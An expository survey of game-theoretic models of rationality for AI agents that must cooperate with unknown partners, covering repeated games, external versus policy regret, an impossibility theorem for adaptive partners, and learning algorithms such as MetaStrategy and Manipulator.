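# Models of rationality for AI agents that must cooperate with humans and with one another

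## Repeated games with an unknown partner

A model of rationality is a set of assumptions about how an agent chooses its actions and learns from the results. Designers of artificial agents need such a model whenever their agent has to work with people, or with another company's agents, whose behaviour they don't know in advance. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem mostly through repeated games, in which two agents face the same decision many times and each can react to the other's earlier choices.

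*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical driving cases. In the first, two brands of self-driving car try to travel in a close convoy. They share a goal and only have to coordinate. In the second, a car needs to cross several busy lanes, and another driver will make room only if the car commits to moving on. Here their interests partly conflict, and trust matters.

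In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) set the goal that an artificial agent should cooperate with others nearly as well as they cooperate with one another. An absolute score would not work as a goal, because what any agent can achieve depends on its partner. For example, if the partner chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, an agent that has to match that choice will succeed half the time, however clever it is.

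The comparison means little until we specify who "those others" are. Suppose the people of one town always meet at the station and the people of another always meet at the market. A visitor who cannot tell which town she is in will miss her first meeting half the time. Usually she can learn from the miss and go to the other place next time, but that won't help if the locals take one miss as proof that she is a stranger and never turn up again. Such partners are a practical concern. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) allows for people who permanently disengage from an AI agent that fails to behave as they expect. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, prove that no learning algorithm can cooperate reliably with every partner that adapts. A designer therefore has to exclude some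 partners, and the resulting guarantee is only as useful as the description of those who remain.

### Stage games and equilibria

A stage game is a single round. Both agents choose an action simultaneously, and a table gives each agent's payoff, a number for how much that agent values the outcome. Two small tables show most of the difficulties. In every cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent who picks the row. The first table is a coordination game, in which each agent gets 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise.

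| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the dilemma, an agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry calls a dilemma pure if the two agents cannot both do better on average than mutual cooperation by independently choosing their actions at random. With symmetric payoffs, this requires each agent's payoff from mutual cooperation to be at least the average of a lone defector's and a lone cooperator's payoffs. The payoffs in the table meet this condition, since that average is 2.

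An agent can choose its action at random using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action and is evaluated by its average payoff. A best response is a strategy with the highest possible average payoff against a given strategy of the partner. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

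The coordination game has three equilibria. Both agents can play A, both can play B, or each can toss a fair coin, matching half the time and earning 0.5 each on average. The dilemma has only one, mutual defection. Equilibrium is a test of whether a pair of strategies is stable, and it doesn't help two strangers choose among several stable pairs. They may both know the coordination game perfectly and still choose different actions. They lack a convention, which is a rule shared by a population for picking one equilibrium when several would do, such as driving on the right.

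Some equilibria are worse than others. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it makes at least one agent better off and neither worse off, and an outcome that nothing dominates is Pareto-efficient. Loftin and colleagues define a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the stage game that no other Nash equilibrium dominates, but here one equilibrium dominates another only if it gives both agents a strictly higher payoff. In the coordination game, this definition includes the two matching equilibria and excludes the coin toss. If matching on A gave each agent 2 and matching on B still gave each 1, only matching on A would qualify.

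The definition is less demanding than it sounds, because it compares equilibria only with other equilibria. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the dilemma, so it counts as Pareto-optimal among equilibria. An agent can therefore meet this standard in the dilemma and still earn only 1 a round, even though mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, the agents play the stage game for many rounds and see each other's actions as they go. A strategy is now a plan that gives a choice of action for every possible history of play. Playing A in every round is one such plan. In an adaptive strategy, the next action depends on what both agents have done so far. The best known is tit-for-tat, in which an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous action.

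An adaptive partner could be following any of an enormous number of strategies. If each player has two actions, a round has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds can produce $4^{10}$ histories, slightly over a million, and the partner may respond differently to each. In a single game, the agent sees how the partner acts along only one of these histories. It therefore cannot simply observe the partner for a while and then compute the best response, as it could if the partner played a fixed mixed strategy.

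Repetition also creates new equilibria. Two agents who both play tit-for-tat in the dilemma cooperate throughout and earn 3 a round. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the stage game, but *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) points out that two agents playing tit-for-tat are in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if it has no last round.

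The argument fails when both agents know which round is last. If they know that play stops after round 100, neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round. Cooperating in round 99 therefore cannot secure cooperation in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, people play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. One way to reconcile the theory with this behavior is to assume that agents ignore very small gains. Cooperating until close to the end is then an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

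Because partners react, an agent's choices shape the behaviour it is trying to learn. Shoham, Powers and Grenager show this in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006) with a game in which the row agent does better in any single round by playing Down than Up, whatever its partner plays. If it keeps playing Down, an attentive partner settles on Left, and the row agent gets 2 a round. If it keeps playing Up, it teaches the partner to play Right, and gets 3 a round. They conclude that in such settings nobody can separate learning from teaching, and that methods that work well for a single learner in a passive environment may not carry over.

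### External regret and policy regret

Regret measures how much better an agent could have done. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the actions of the agent and its partner in round $t$, let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's payoff, and let the game last $T$ rounds. External regret is what the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves, minus what the agent earned:

$$R^{\text{ext}} = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a,b_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,b_t)$$

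The partner's moves $b_t$ stay put in this formula while the agent's own moves change. Policy regret lets both change. It is what the best alternative strategy would have earned if the partner had responded to it, minus what the agent earned:

$$R^{\text{pol}} = \max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t^{\pi},b_t^{\pi}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t,b_t)$$

Here $a_t^{\pi}$ and $b_t^{\pi}$ are the moves the two players would have made if the agent had followed strategy $\pi$ from the start. If either player randomises, the sums become expected values. Loftin and Oliehoek use a version that compares average payoffs over an endless game, and call it adaptive regret.

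External regret and policy regret differ when the partner plays tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 300, because tit-for-tat cooperates in every round too. Defecting against those same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 400, so the external regret is 100, or 1 a round. But the agent could not have earned 400, since tit-for-tat would have answered the first defection with one of its own. The most that any strategy can earn against tit-for-tat is 301, by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, so the policy regret is 1 in total.

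An agent that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 103. Its partner cooperates once and then defects 99 times. No single action does better than defection against that sequence, so the agent's external regret is zero. Its policy regret is 301 minus 103, or 198.

| Strategy against tit-for-tat | Payoff per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
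|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Always defect | 1.03 | 0 | 1.98 |

The agent with zero external regret earns about a third as much as the other one. In this table, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so an agent's external regret is the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Shoham and colleagues draw the same lesson for the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an agent required to have no regret must constantly defect.

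In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) define policy regret to fix this. They describe ordinary regret as comparing the agent with a situation that could never occur, in which the partner reacts to the agent's original moves while the agent plays different ones. An agent could also game ordinary regret by finding an action that provokes the partner into making every option equally bad, and then repeating it. Its regret would stop growing because the alternatives would look as poor as its own choice, but it would have learned nothing about how to do well. Always defecting against tit-for-tat comes close to this.

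An agent cannot keep both measures low against tit-for-tat. If it cooperates in a tenth of the rounds, its external regret is 0.1 a round. Tit-for-tat then also cooperates in about a tenth of the rounds, which limits the agent's average payoff to about 1.3 and leaves a policy regret of at least 1.7. Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that such conflicts exist more generally: in some settings, any sequence of play that does well on one measure must do badly on the other. They also find that when the partner uses a suitable learning algorithm, a wide class of algorithms keeps both kinds of regret low. Liu and colleagues object that this second finding compares the agent only with fixed actions and assumes partners whose behaviour hardly depends on recent rounds. That assumption excludes tit-for-tat, whose moves depend only on the previous round.

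Policy regret is a better measure than external regret when the partner reacts to the agent's actions. But many known algorithms keep external regret low against every possible partner, and no algorithm can do this for policy regret.

### Three choices behind every model

Proving that an agent will cooperate requires specifying which partners the proof covers, what counts as success, and what the agent knows before play begins.

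The assumed class of partners can consist of people or programs that act nearly optimally for the task, which Loftin and Oliehoek describe as the usual assumption in work on deep reinforcement learning. It can also consist of partners that react only to the last few moves, or of learners with long memories. A narrow class makes proofs easier but makes it more likely that a real partner falls outside it. Shoham and colleagues ask that the class be reasonable in itself and contain opponents of interest, but it is impossible to prove mathematically that a class meets this requirement.

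Success can mean low regret of either kind, payoffs close to those of a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, or a high enough payoff for the partner. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, judge an agent by how far its partner's payoff falls below what the partner would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner, and *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* uses the same measure. To meet this benchmark in the coordination game, the agent must match its partner in nearly every round. In the dilemma the benchmark is only 1, so an agent that holds its partner at mutual defection still meets it.

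Before play begins, both agents may know the payoffs, or the payoffs may depend on a private type, the parameter that determines what an agent wants. An agent may know its partner's conventions or have to guess them, and it may have records of how similar partners have dealt with one another. It must learn the rest during play, when a mistake can make the partner stop cooperating.

| Work | Partners | Success | Known beforehand |
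|---|---|---|---|
| Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) | Adaptive partners against whom each fixed action has the same long-run payoff, whatever came before | No policy regret in the long run | The agent's own payoffs |
| Shoham and colleagues (2006) | A class that the designer names | Near-best payoff against that class, a safe minimum against others, good results against a copy of itself | The game |
| Loftin and colleagues (2023) | Rational learners that also cooperate with one another | Low regret against anyone, near-equilibrium payoffs within the group | Both agents' payoffs and a shared convention |
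| Loftin and colleagues (2024) | Members of one such group, with private payoffs | A partner that does nearly as well as in its worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium | Records of members playing one another, with their types |

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that the combination in the first row is impossible. A partner can keep an agent from ever finding out which action is best, even if the partner's long-run response to every fixed action is perfectly dependable.

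## Why no strategy can cooperate with every adaptive partner

Loftin and Oliehoek begin with a game between a learning agent, Alice, and her partner, Bob. Alice picks a row and Bob picks a column. The table shows what Alice gets.

| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Down | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Alice gets her highest payoff when she plays Up and Bob plays Left, or when she plays Down and Bob plays Right. She gets nothing from Up and Right or from Down and Left. Bob can also play Safe, which gives her 1 whatever she plays.

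### One wrong first move

Suppose Bob follows a grim-trigger strategy. He opens with Left and stays there as long as Alice plays Up, but if she deviates even once, he plays Safe for the rest of the game. Suppose a second kind of Bob does the same with Right and Down. If Alice knew which Bob she had, she could play the matching row forever and earn 2 a round.

She doesn't know which Bob she is facing, and she has to move before she sees him do anything. If she opens with Up with probability $p$ and then sticks with whatever works, her long-run average is $2p + (1-p) = 1+p$ against the Bob who likes Left and $2-p$ against the Bob who likes Right. The lower of the two is highest when $p$ is one half, where both are 3/2. A coin flip therefore gives her the best worst-case average, which is half a point a round less than she could have had by knowing Bob's preference in advance. She learns his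 preference if her first move misses, but from then on he only plays Safe.

Arora and colleagues prove a similar result with an even simpler partner. The partner responds to a single opening action, which can be any action that the learner plays first with some positive probability $p$. If she opens with it, the partner makes her lose 1 in every later round, whatever she plays. If she opens with anything else, she never loses. Her expected loss over $T$ rounds is about $pT$, while always playing any other action would have given her no loss. Her external regret is still zero.

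The test can also be much harder to pass than a coin flip. In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, de Farias and Megiddo describe an opponent in matching pennies. In this game, the learner wins a point when the two coins differ and loses one when they match. The opponent has a secret string of heads and tails. If the learner's first moves match the string, the opponent plays tails forever, and the learner can win every later round by playing heads. Otherwise the opponent tosses a fair coin forever, and the learner breaks even on average. If the string is ten moves long, a learner who guesses at random has one chance in 1,024 of matching it.

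### Partners that forgive

In all of these examples the partner holds a grudge. De Farias and Megiddo's remedy is to assume that he doesn't. They call an opponent flexible if the learner can find out what any of her options is worth by trying it for long enough, whatever has happened before. Formally, each option $e$ has a value $\mu_e$, and there are constants $c$ and $\tau > 1/4$ such that, after every possible history and for every number of rounds $s$,

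$$\mathbb{E}\left|\,\bar{u}_s(e) - \mu_e\,\right| \le \frac{c}{s^{\tau}},$$

where $\bar{u}_s(e)$ is the learner's average payoff if she follows option $e$ for the next $s$ rounds. The constants may not depend on the history. With $c = 1$ and $\tau = 1/2$, for example, a trial of 10,000 rounds gives the value of an option to within 0.01 on average, even if Alice has spent the previous million rounds doing something foolish.

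Against such an opponent, trial and error works if the trials are long enough. De Farias and Megiddo give an algorithm that follows one option for several rounds in a row, records what it actually earned, and stays one round longer each time it returns to that option. In its $i$-th phase, it picks an option at random with probability $1/i$ and otherwise picks the one with the best record. They prove that its average payoff eventually matches that of the best option.

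Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma shows why the length of a trial matters. Suppose Alice's partner plays tit-for-tat, with the same payoffs as earlier. If she switches from cooperation to defection for $n$ rounds, she gets 4 once and then 1 each time, an average of $1 + 3/n$. If she switches from defection to cooperation for $n$ rounds, she gets 0 once and then 3 each time, an average of $3 - 3/n$. Defection therefore looks better in trials of one round, by 4 to 0, but cooperation is ahead in trials of ten rounds, by 2.7 to 1.3.

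Flexibility is still a strong requirement, because it excludes some very ordinary learners. In fictitious play, Bob plays a best response to the frequencies of Alice's past actions. Suppose they play the coordination game in which matching pays 1, and Alice switches to B after $k$ rounds of A. Bob keeps playing A until her B's catch up with her A's, which takes another $k$ rounds, and Alice earns nothing during that time. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, no single pair of constants $c$ and $\tau$ covers every case. Bob is therefore not flexible, even though he always switches eventually if Alice keeps playing B.

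Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker property. A partner is open-ended if past mistakes never change the long-run average payoff of an action. If Alice keeps to one action, her average will eventually be the same as if she had played it from the start, although Bob may take a long time to respond, and the wait may grow with the length of the history. Every flexible partner is open-ended, since the bound above forces the average towards the same $\mu_e$ after every history.

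| Partner | Open-ended | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | No | No |
| Fictitious play in the coordination game | Yes | No |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes |

With an open-ended partner, nothing Alice does can ruin the game for good. Only her long-run average counts, and no finite amount of experimenting needs to lower it, so a patient learner seems able to manage such a partner.

### The theorem

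It turns out that patience isn't enough. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that, when Alice has $N$ actions, every algorithm she could use has some open-ended partner against whom her long-run policy regret per round is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2,$$

where $\delta$ is a positive number that we can make as small as we like. Ignoring $\delta$, the bound takes these values:

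| Number of actions | Regret per round, at least |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.48 |

With two actions, the formula gives a bound of zero, which is uninformative. The bound approaches one half as the number of actions grows. Its exact value matters less than whether it is positive, because multiplying all the payoffs in a game by ten would also multiply the regret by ten. An algorithm that learned to cooperate would have a long-run regret of zero.

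### How the proof works

In a larger version of the table with the Safe column, Alice has $N$ rows instead of two, and Bob has a matching column for each row as well as Safe. Bob secretly chooses one favourite row. He wants to make it impossible for Alice to discover which one, but he must also remain open-ended, so he must always be willing to reward that row eventually.

Bob relies mainly on Safe. While he plays it, Alice gets 1 whatever she does, so she learns nothing from her payoffs about which row he favours. Bob knows her algorithm, so he can work out how she would behave if she saw only Safe.

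**Alice stops experimenting.** Suppose Alice tries every row a thousand times and then keeps the one with the best record. Bob plays Safe until she has finished experimenting, so all the records are the same, and she breaks the tie by keeping, say, the first row. Bob picks a different row as his favourite. From then on he would reward that row as soon as she played it, but she never does. She earns 1 a round forever, although she could earn 2 a round by switching to Bob's favourite.

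She can't avoid this by randomising. If she settles on a row at random, Bob picks the row she is least likely to choose, which she chooses with probability at most $1/N$. He then waits until a round by which she has almost certainly settled.

If Alice keeps experimenting forever, with longer and longer trials, Bob can wait slightly longer than each trial lasts. In Loftin and Oliehoek's illustration, Bob predicts that Alice will play a row for the next $n$ rounds and then switch. He plays Safe for $n+1$ rounds and moves to the matching column only if she is still playing that row. He waits 1,001 rounds if she gives the row a thousand, and 1,000,001 if she later gives it a million.

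Each of these waits is finite, so if Alice simply stayed, she would eventually get her payoff of 2 per round. Bob is therefore open-ended, but he isn't flexible, because there is no limit to how long the next wait might be.

If Alice chooses the length of her trials at random, Bob can't be sure of outlasting her, but he can make it very likely. Since she never settles, the chance that a given trial lasts at least $n$ rounds falls towards zero as $n$ grows. Bob picks a wait long enough that her chance of outlasting him is below $\delta/2$ in the first trial, below $\delta/4$ in the second, below $\delta/8$ in the third, and so on. Over infinitely many trials these bounds add up to $\delta$, so her chance of ever reaching the reward is below $\delta$.

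**Alice might do either.** She could toss a coin at the start to decide whether to settle, or experiment less and less often so that she may or may not stop. Bob can't tell from her moves which of these is happening, so he combines the two tricks:

- He picks as his favourite the row that she is least likely to settle on.
- He plays Safe until a round by which she has almost certainly settled, if she is ever going to.
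- From then on, whenever she tries his favourite row, he waits longer than she would stay if she were only experimenting.

If Alice has settled on the favourite row, she will outlast any wait and get her reward, but she is unlikely to have settled on it if she has many rows to choose from. If she hasn't, she almost always leaves too early. The theorem's formula is only a lower bound on her loss. In this table, an Alice who never settles loses nearly the whole difference between 2 and 1.

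We could judge Alice more leniently by comparing her payoff only with what she could still get from the current point in the game, ignoring opportunities that are gone forever. This is the idea behind what Loftin and Oliehoek call open-ended regret. It makes a large difference against a grim trigger, because once Bob has switched to Safe for good, no better payoff is available to her. But against an open-ended Bob, her best row is still worth 2 after any history, so the same Bob defeats her on this measure too.

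### How far the result reaches

The theorem allows Bob to depend on Alice. She fixes her algorithm first, and then someone constructs a partner who exploits it. If we fixed Bob's waiting times first, we could easily write an Alice who waits longer. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every open-ended partner, and a designer who claims one is mistaken. It doesn't identify a single partner whom no agent can work with. Nor does it tell us how often an agent will meet a partner who defeats it, since real drivers and customers haven't studied the agent's source code in order to leave one round after it gives up.

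Bob may also be impossible to build. To choose how long to wait, he has to distinguish an Alice who will stay on a row forever from one who will stay for a very long time and then leave, and no finite simulation of her algorithm can always do that. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether the impossibility result still holds if Bob must be computable.

If Alice's algorithm is a deterministic program, Bob can be a program too. If Bob always plays Safe, Alice either eventually settles on one row or keeps changing rows forever. If she settles, Bob's program only needs to contain a different row and the round after which she stops changing. If she keeps changing, his program can simulate her at the start of each trial to find out when she will leave. One of these two programs will work, though we may not know which one to write.

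Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, prove something close to this for agents that discount future rewards. They show that no computable deterministic policy does well on average, in the long run, in every computable deterministic environment. In their proof, the environment runs the policy to predict the agent's action and rewards the agent only for taking a different one. They note that this doesn't rule out a computable policy that makes random choices, since running the program can't predict those choices. Randomised learners are also the difficult case for Bob.

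Restricting Bob to computer programs might help. There are only countably many programs, so Alice could in principle list every possible partner and work through the list. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, show that such a search succeeds for any countable class of environments that let the agent recover quickly. Recovery is quick if, after any $k$ bad actions, an agent that learned which environment it was in could catch up with one that had acted optimally all along, except for a loss that becomes negligible compared with $k$ as $k$ grows.

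A Bob who always outwaits Alice doesn't meet that condition, because he can take as long to start cooperating as the whole interaction has lasted so far. If recovery is always possible but may be slow, Ryabko and Hutter can guarantee only that the agent's average comes close to the best value infinitely often, and it may fall well below that value in between. They also construct a countable class of environments where recovery takes time proportional to the length of the earlier mistakes, and no policy reaches the best long-run average in all of them. So limiting the possible partners to a countable list does not by itself guarantee that one strategy can achieve the best long-run average with each of them.

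Other positive results depend on similar assumptions. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the method's regret per round goes to zero, provided that the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes and the agent discounts the future in a suitable way. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* gives a computable algorithm that is, in a certain sense, asymptotically as good as any computable strategy. But the programs on the algorithm's list are strategies that the learner could follow, so the result doesn't show that she can cope with every program that Bob might be. Loftin and Oliehoek's question about randomised learners and computable open-ended partners appears to be still open.

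### Impossibility results in other settings

Related results suggest that the difficulty isn't specific to this construction. *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (2012) had already shown that no player can be sure of avoiding regret if even one player responds slightly to the others. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the problem to games in which the agents' actions also change the situation they face next. In such games, any learner's policy regret must grow in proportion to the length of play against an opponent who remembers the learner's past policies and adapts to them.

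Liu and colleagues show that even a partner with a very short memory can defect forever in response to a single early action. They take a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before and give Bob two extra opening moves, both of which give Alice a payoff of zero. In the second round, Bob copies Alice's first action if he opened with one of these moves, and does the opposite if he opened with the other. From the third round on, he repeats his previous action. Since he knows Alice's algorithm, he can choose his opening so that he defects forever with a probability of at least one half.

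From the second round on, Alice then averages at most 2.5 a round, which she would get by defecting against a Bob who cooperates half the time. With the right first move, she would have faced a Bob who always cooperates and earned at least 3 a round. This Bob needs to remember only the previous round, because his own last action records whether Alice passed the test. Arora and colleagues assume a different kind of bounded memory, in which the learner's payoff depends only on her own last few actions, so Bob cannot use his actions to keep track of the result. Liu and colleagues prevent him from doing so by requiring the influence of older rounds to fade exponentially.

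Bob's behavior in the theorem is odd, because if he gets the same payoffs as Alice, waiting lowers his payoff as much as hers, and he could double what he earns by meeting her one trial earlier. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest excluding such partners by assuming something about how people reason, for example that they do as well as their limited computing power allows, or that they think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. An older approach makes no assumption about the partner's reasons and guarantees good results only against a class of partners the designer specifies.

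## Guarantees for a named class of partners

The simplest class a designer can name is stationary partners, who draw their actions from the same mixed strategy in every round, whatever has happened before. In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, Bowling and Veloso (2002) set two requirements for a learning algorithm. The first, which they called rationality, is that the algorithm settles on a best response if its partner settles on a stationary strategy. The second, convergence, is that the algorithm itself settles on a stationary strategy. No rational algorithm can converge against every partner, so they required convergence only in self-play, where an agent meets a copy of itself. If two copies of a rational algorithm both converge, each plays a best response to the other, so they are at a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

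Bowling and Veloso's algorithm provably does this in games with two players and two actions each. *AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) extends the result to any number of players and actions. Its algorithm computes an equilibrium before play starts, then plays in epochs of growing length. After each epoch, it checks how often each player chose each action. If the frequencies match the equilibrium, it keeps playing its part of the equilibrium. If they don't match but look stable from one epoch to the next, it moves towards a best response. Otherwise it discards its history and restarts from the equilibrium. The proof for self-play assumes that all copies computed the same equilibrium.

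In 2004, Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, objected that both criteria constrain how an agent plays, when its designer cares about what it earns. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a rational and convergent algorithm must end in mutual defection, and so earn less than two tit-for-tat players. Their other example is Chicken:

| | Dare | Yield |
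|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Yield | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Two agents who take turns daring and yielding earn 2.5 each on average. If both use the same stationary strategy and choose independently, they can earn at most about 2.08 each, because they sometimes both dare.

Conitzer and Sandholm defend the older goal. They argue that an algorithm should at least be able to reach an equilibrium of the stage game, though they welcome better outcomes. Whether two strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game depends on how much the agents value future payoffs, which an algorithm may not know. For an agent that cares only about the current round, only the stage game matters.

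That defence doesn't help when the partner keeps adapting. *Joint Action Learners in Competitive Stochastic Games* (Parashkevov, 2007) describes a partner that Chang and Kaelbling built to exploit one of Bowling and Veloso's algorithms. It holds a strategy steady until the learner has adapted to it, then switches to one that beats the learner's new strategy. It repeats this for as long as the game lasts, so its winnings grow without limit.

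### Three thresholds

Powers and Shoham made the class of partners a parameter that the designer fills in, and set a minimum payoff for each kind of partner the agent might meet:

- **Targeted optimality.** Against a partner in the target class, the agent's average payoff is at least $V_{\text{BR}} - \varepsilon$, where $V_{\text{BR}}$ is what a best response to that partner would earn.
- **Compatibility.** In self-play, it is at least $V_{\text{selfPlay}} - \varepsilon$, where $V_{\text{selfPlay}}$ is the agent's payoff in whichever Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium is worst for it.
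- **Safety.** Against anyone at all, it is at least $V_{\text{security}} - \varepsilon$. The security value is the highest average that the agent can guarantee whatever its partner does:

$$V_{\text{security}} = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} \mathbb{E}\,[u(\pi_1,\pi_2)]$$

The strategy that achieves this maximum is called the maximin strategy. The agent must reach all three thresholds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ the designer picks. It must do so within a number of rounds polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of outcomes in the stage game and the spread of its payoffs.

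| Game | Security value | Self-play threshold | Best equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

In Chicken, as in the dilemma, two copies can meet the self-play threshold while earning far less than they could.

### MetaStrategy

Powers and Shoham's first algorithm, MetaStrategy, meets the three thresholds when the target class is the stationary partners. It works as follows.

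1. **Try to lead.** The agent plays the mixed strategy that would earn it the most if the partner replied with a best response. In Chicken this is Dare, which earns 4 if the partner yields.
2. **Consider giving way.** If leading earns less than it should, the agent switches with some probability to a near-best response to what the partner has done so far.
3. **Test the partner.** The agent compares the partner's action frequencies at the start with its recent ones. If they are close, it treats the partner as stationary and plays a near-best response to the record.
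4. **Choose for everyone else.** If the partner has changed but leading has paid off, the agent goes on leading. If neither holds, it uses a version of fictitious play that looks only at recent rounds.
5. **Watch the payoff.** Whenever its recent average drops below the security value, the agent plays the maximin strategy for a while.

The second step matters when two copies meet. In Chicken, both start with Dare and get 0. Eventually one happens to switch to Yield while the other is still daring. The one that yielded has only seen its partner dare, so it classes the partner as stationary and keeps yielding. The other has seen its partner change, and its own strategy now earns 4, so it keeps daring. The copies have reached an unequal equilibrium.

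Powers and Shoham prove that a training period proportional to $(b/\varepsilon)^3/\delta$ is sufficient, where $b$ is the spread of the payoffs. Halving the permitted shortfall $\varepsilon$ therefore makes this period eight times as long.

A tournament compared MetaStrategy with ten other algorithms on games from GAMUT, a suite that generates random examples of many well-known games. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted. MetaStrategy earned more than the other ten against every partner except itself. The best way to play against MetaStrategy was to lead and never give way, since it always yields to a partner that does this.

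### Partners who remember k rounds

Tit-for-tat isn't stationary, so MetaStrategy has no guarantee of cooperating with it. A year later, Powers and Shoham's *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* widened the target class to partners whose action depends only on the last $k$ rounds. Without some such limit, an agent could learn too little about its partner from a single game.

Even $k=1$ allows the grim trigger, which can keep punishing an old defection by conditioning on its own last action. Powers and Shoham suggest either restricting the class or lowering the target. The designer can restrict the class to partners who react only to the agent's moves, or to partners who give every action some probability after every history. The lower target would be the best average still available after an arbitrary opening.

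A new algorithm, Manipulator, keeps the plan of MetaStrategy but replaces two of its parts. It starts with a version of Godfather, a strategy by Littman and Stone. Godfather picks an outcome that gives both agents more than their security values and plays its own part in it. If the partner doesn't play its part, Godfather holds the partner to its security value until it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather amounts to tit-for-tat when the outcome it picks is mutual cooperation. Manipulator's version adds some randomness so that the agent can see how the partner reacts to different histories.

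The other new part of Manipulator is its best response. It counts what the partner does after each history of length $k$ and works out which repeating sequence of its own actions would earn the most. Against tit-for-tat, that sequence is to cooperate every time. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 4 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.

Manipulator meets the three thresholds after a training period that depends on

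$$\frac{|A|^k}{\lambda},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of possible outcomes of a round and $\lambda$ is the smallest probability that the partner gives to any action. For partners who react only to the agent's moves, $\lambda$ counts as 1. With two actions each, $|A|^k$ is 4 when the partner remembers one round, 1,024 for five rounds and over a million for ten. The agent can't skip any of these histories, because the partner might be generous after only one of them.

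The $\lambda$ is needed because some histories occur only when the partner does something rare. Powers and Shoham give the example of a partner in the prisoner's dilemma who keeps cooperating once both agents have cooperated. After defecting, this partner returns to cooperation only if the agent has just cooperated, and then only with a small probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the agent has to cooperate for about a thousand rounds, without gaining anything, before it can tell this partner from one who always defects.

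A cleverer algorithm can't avoid the exponential growth. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) proves that for every algorithm there is a game, and a partner who remembers $m$ rounds, that together cost the algorithm on the order of

$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{A^{m-1}B^{m-1}\,T}$$

over $T$ rounds, where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions available to the agent and its partner. The result holds for $m \geq 2$ and partners with at least three actions, even if the agent knows $m$. To keep the loss per round below a fixed level, the agent needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $m$.

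### The tournament results

Powers and Shoham entered Manipulator in the same kind of tournament, again scoring the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds. It had the best results in nearly every type of game and the highest payoff in self-play. It also did best against the partners it was built for, such as Godfather and randomly generated strategies with a short memory. Against partners outside the target classes of both algorithms, MetaStrategy did slightly better, mainly because Manipulator must keep exploring during its opening.

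Plain Godfather beat Manipulator in the prisoner's dilemma, where it sends a clearer signal and waits longer for its partner to cooperate. This persistence hurt it in games where an agent has to adapt to its partner. Manipulator was weaker in purely competitive games such as matching pennies, where no agreement can benefit both players.

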